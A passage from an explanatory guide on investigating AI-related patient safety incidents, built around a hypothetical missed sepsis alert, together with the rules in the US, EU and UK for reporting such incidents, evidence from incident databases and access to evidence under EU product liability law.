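|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Enter the true temperature | Score of 48, no alert | Not if this were the only correction |
| Faulty integration | Add the lactate result | Score of 57, no alert | Not if this were the only correction |
| Wrong input and faulty integration together | Correct both | Score of 64, alert at about 11 p.m. | Probably |
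| Model error | Check the score when all the inputs are right | 64, above the threshold | No, since the model would have flagged her |
| Change in the patient population | Compare today's patients with those on whom the hospital first tested the model | Twice as many are over 80, and the model misses more of them | No, since it would have flagged her |
| Misleading display | Show the original screen to ten doctors and a corrected one to ten others | Three open the lactate result with the original and eight with the corrected screen | Possibly |
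| Acceptance of a visibly wrong output | Work out what would have followed if the doctor had rejected the label | Treatment from about 11:40 p.m. | Probably |

Testing the causes only one at a time would have misled the investigators. Correcting the temperature alone doesn't produce an alert, and neither does adding the lactate alone, so each fault looks harmless, but together they kept the score below 60. Investigators should therefore also test combinations of faults, starting with those that affect the same score.

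The display mattered because the label had no time on it and no warning that a result was missing. The doctor was looking at a score from 10 p.m., an hour before the laboratory reported the lactate. With only ten doctors in each group, the difference between three and eight could still be due to chance, but adding the time and a warning is easy enough to do anyway.

The change in the patient population didn't cause this death, but the hospital still has to address that change because the next patient over 80 may get a low score even if every input is correct. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a similar problem in the US veterans' health system, where a model in system-wide use produced more false positives over time, so a smaller share of its alerts were correct.

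"Probably" in the table covers two judgments. An alert or a more sceptical doctor would very likely have brought antibiotics forward by more than six hours. It is less certain that the woman would then have lived, because many patients her age die of sepsis even with prompt treatment. The investigators should give the family both answers separately.

*Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* sorts errors by whether they arise at the input or output stage. A hospital using this scheme would still have to examine the display and the clinician's response separately.

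### When the finding is "the clinician should have caught it"

The doctor should have questioned a "low risk" label next to a blood pressure of 86/48. But if the investigation stops there, the hospital will keep losing lactate results, and the next patient's safety will depend on a more alert doctor.

The finding also doesn't explain why he accepted the label. In the earlier example, 855 of the 865 patients without an alert did not have sepsis, so he will have learned from experience to trust a low score. If seven of ten colleagues shown the same screen also fail to open the lactate result, the problem isn't unique to him.

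A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch errors should already know from its own tests that they miss some. Finding afterwards that a clinician missed one therefore adds nothing new. Investigators should instead ask why the hospital had no other protection, such as an automatic warning when a result fails to arrive.

None of this excuses a doctor who never examined the patient. A separate review can decide whether the doctor met the standard of care. The protections that apply in that review cover clinicians who follow the software as well as those who override it.

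Blaming a person can also hide a problem with a product. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose heart scan analysis from the company HeartFlow came back negative in 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a new scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and the software had worked properly. Babic and colleagues therefore think the FDA's database misclassifies the case by recording it as an injury linked to the device. HeartFlow may have been right, but it was judging its own product, and its conclusion doesn't explain why the analyst made the mistake or why nobody caught it before the result reached the hospital.

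### Checking other patients and closing the case

A fault that affects one patient may be affecting many. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), a Pennsylvania state agency, describes a nurse who noticed at about 10 p.m. on a Sunday that her pager was not receiving alarms from a patient's heart monitor. She sent test pages to her colleagues and found that none of the pagers on her unit worked. She assigned a nurse to watch every patient on the central monitor and alerted the nursing supervisor. The failure affected the whole hospital, and no other unit had noticed. Engineers had the alarms working again by 12:30 a.m. The equipment may not have involved AI, but a silent failure of an AI tool calls for the same response.

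In the sepsis case, the hospital should start looking for other affected patients as soon as it suspects that lactate results are missing, without waiting for the full investigation. Suppose the model scored 1,080 patients in the nine days since the code changed, and 240 of them had a lactate test. When staff add the missing results and rerun the model, 22 more patients cross the alert threshold. Six are still in hospital, so doctors see them immediately. Nurses phone the other 16 or their families the same day. If about 30% of alerts are true, as in the earlier example, six or seven of the 22 may have had sepsis.

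The closing report should set out what happened, the evidence for and against each cause, and what the investigators could not establish. Each remedy needs a named person, a date and a test. For example, if the remedy is that the screen shows no risk label when a result is missing, staff can test it with an invented patient. Reminding staff to stay vigilant is a poor remedy because nobody can tell whether it has worked.

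The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, expects a hospital to complete a full analysis and a plan of action within 45 business days of learning of a death or severe harm of this kind. The family, the staff involved and the software's maker should receive the findings.

### Where to report, and by when

A hospital often has to report an incident to outside bodies before it knows the cause. Under the FDA's device reporting regulation (21 CFR Part 803), a hospital must report a death when it has information reasonably suggesting that a device may have contributed. User error counts as a possible contribution, so the hospital must report even if it thinks the doctor was at fault.

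| Route | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Hospitals | Deaths, to the FDA and the maker; serious injuries, to the maker | 10 working days |
| FDA device reports | Makers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
| US patient safety organisations | Hospitals, voluntarily | Any safety event or near miss | None |
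| EU device vigilance | Makers | Incidents that led, or might have led, to death or serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI | Serious incidents, but only breaches of fundamental rights if the AI is a medical device | 15 days; 10 for a death |
| Device vigilance in Great Britain | Makers | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |

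The FDA doesn't require American hospitals to report malfunctions that harmed nobody, and it exempts doctors' offices from the reporting regulation altogether. Reporting is voluntary for individual health professionals.

Patient safety organisations are federally listed bodies that collect confidential reports from hospitals and look for patterns. Federal law keeps the analysis a hospital prepares for them out of most lawsuits. It doesn't protect the original records, such as the chart and the software's logs, so a hospital can't hide those by sending them to such an organisation.

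Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers incidents that a high-risk system leads to "directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" matters for decision support because a doctor's decision nearly always comes between the software and the harm. The hospital must inform the system's provider immediately. According to Taylor Wessing, "immediately" means within 24 hours in the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on the article.

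If an AI system is a medical device, deaths are reported under the medical device rules, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. All of Article 73 would apply to an emergency triage tool that isn't a medical device. The article was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for those. It will therefore probably have little effect on hospitals before December 2027.

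In the UK, staff and patients can report a suspected problem with a device through the Yellow Card scheme of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. NHS organisations in England also record safety events, including near misses, in a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, whether or not a device was involved.

#### Tools that fall outside the device rules

Device reporting doesn't cover software that isn't legally a device. In the United States, decision support that meets Congress's four conditions isn't a device, and note-taking software and general chatbots usually aren't either. A sepsis model that issues urgent alerts is probably a device under the FDA's guidance, but the hospital should check how the maker classifies it. If the hospital built the model, there may be no outside manufacturer to receive the report.

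EU device law also generally excludes note-taking software and general chatbots, and Article 73 covers them only if their use counts as high-risk. If neither applies, the hospital's own incident system may be the only one that records a mistake.

#### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, issued in September 2025, addresses this gap by telling hospitals to treat AI events like any other patient safety event. Examples include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a sharp fall in performance after an update. Hospitals should record these events internally, send details without patients' names to a patient safety organisation or similar body, and also report them through the FDA's channels if the tool is a regulated device. They should also put a named person in charge of AI safety and agree with vendors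 on how to report problems to each other.

The guidance is voluntary. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI argue that voluntary, anonymous reports let hospitals learn from each other without a regulatory burden that could hold back innovation. Staff may report more openly if no regulator is involved, but a hospital that ignores its own mistakes is the least likely to volunteer them. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for hospitals based on the guidance, according to 24x7, a trade magazine.

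### What the records show

In 2023, Lyell and colleagues published an early analysis of FDA reports on devices that use machine learning. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 16% of the 266 reports described actual harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care, and only 4% near misses.

Babic and colleagues examined a larger set, 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023 on AI devices that the FDA had cleared. About 91% were for malfunctions. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. These counts don't show that the two products were the most dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and their makers may have reported more diligently.

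The reports were also poor evidence about individual events. None gave the location, and 32% lacked a date. The database listed two deaths, but each report either stated that the death was unrelated to the device or gave no sign that the device was involved.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study, counted only 489 reports, concerning 36 of 691 devices. The reports comprised 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Researchers can reach different totals partly because they have to find AI devices by name or product type. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that the standard device categories have no codes for AI.

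The Patient Safety Authority searched a limited sample of Pennsylvania's incident reports and found very few in which AI had caused or contributed to an event. In most of the reports that mentioned AI, it had helped to prevent or detect a problem, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. In one of the few harmful cases, a new program produced so many notifications that staff reportedly took longer to notice an urgent finding.

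#### Chat tools in the veterans' health system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patients' information. For the *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), inspectors from the VA Office of Inspector General searched the department's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI.

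Staff were using the tools. Nearly 11,000 people were active on an internal discussion site about VA GPT over 90 days. Of 135 prompts staff shared in one application, 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes or summarising care.

Errors were also likely. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical text in which Asgari and colleagues found false or invented content at a rate of 1.5% and rated 44% of it serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. If that rate is per sentence, about 15 in every 1,000 sentences would be false, with six or seven of those errors serious. The study didn't test VA's own tools, but its results make it hard to believe that 180,000 reports a year contained no AI error.

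VA also could not identify which records staff had written with AI, so it could not go back and check them. It had classified a note-taking tool with a similar function as high-impact and applied the required safeguards to it, but it had not classified the chat tools as high-impact. Officials compared the chat tools to search engines. The VA Office of Inspector General rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text, such as a draft of a patient's record, while a search engine finds existing pages.

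The department has promised to add an AI category to its reporting system, train staff to report AI errors, and write rules for clinical use of the chat tools. Its target date is April 2027.

### Why near misses and accepted errors go unrecorded

When a nurse rejects a wrong alert, nothing happens to the patient, and she has other work to do. If a report takes ten minutes, she won't write one for each of the 95 false alerts in the earlier example. The hospital then loses evidence about the model's weaknesses that it could have collected without harm to a patient.

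Errors that clinicians accept are even harder to record because, as the Patient Safety Authority notes, a clinician may follow a bad recommendation and discover the mistake only much later. Staff may also not know that a device uses AI, or may not mention it. On a reporting form, a safety manager at VA may file an event under what happened to the patient, such as a late diagnosis, and never record that software was involved. The AI lead at VA's patient safety centre told inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

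Some errors can't be detected from a single report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be working properly, since one in five such patients should be. The fault would be clear only across many patients, for example if just 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance had the disease. They also describe a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it, which none of them would think to report as a malfunction.

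Reviewers who read patients' records find errors that incident reports miss. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 ended up in the final record. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse event that the researchers attributed to the tool. Many bad recommendations may therefore do no lasting harm, but a hospital that investigates only after an injury won't find out how many of them its clinicians accept.

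Routine audits can find some of these errors. A hospital can also put a "this was wrong" button beside each recommendation. Pressing it automatically saves the tool's version, inputs and output. The hospital's incident form should ask whether any software influenced the decision and list the hospital's tools, so that staff don't have to know which ones use AI. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority asks staff to write "AI" in the description, name the software, and give the context, contributing factors and outcome.

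### Access to evidence under Europe's new liability law

If the woman's daughter sues, she will need evidence controlled by the hospital and the maker. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will help her claim against the maker because it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence and expressly counts software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026, so the 1985 directive will still govern claims over many tools that hospitals already use.

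Under Article 9, the daughter must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The chart, the score and the hospital's closing report might be enough. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of what the model does when a result is missing. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The maker can ask the court to keep trade secrets confidential, but their secrecy doesn't automatically excuse it from disclosing them. The court can also require the maker to present evidence, such as a log file, in an easily understood form.

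If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the harm, the court must presume whichever of these the claimant shows is likely. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

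In the sepsis case, the maker would argue that the hospital changed the code and the doctor ignored the blood pressure. Under Article 13, such mistakes by others don't reduce what the maker owes the family if a defect in the product also caused the death. National law may let the maker recover part of the money from the hospital. The family would still have to prove a defect, perhaps that the label didn't warn of a missing result. If the court found none, they would have to rely on an ordinary negligence claim against the hospital.

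Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant holds. If the family sues only the maker, their access to the hospital's logs depends on national rules. A hospital that develops a model for its own use may count as a manufacturer, and would then have the same duty to disclose.

Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. The right to sue generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs for only six months, so a hospital that deletes them on that schedule could destroy evidence long before a family knows it is needed. After any serious event, the hospital should keep the whole file until the deadline for claims has passed.
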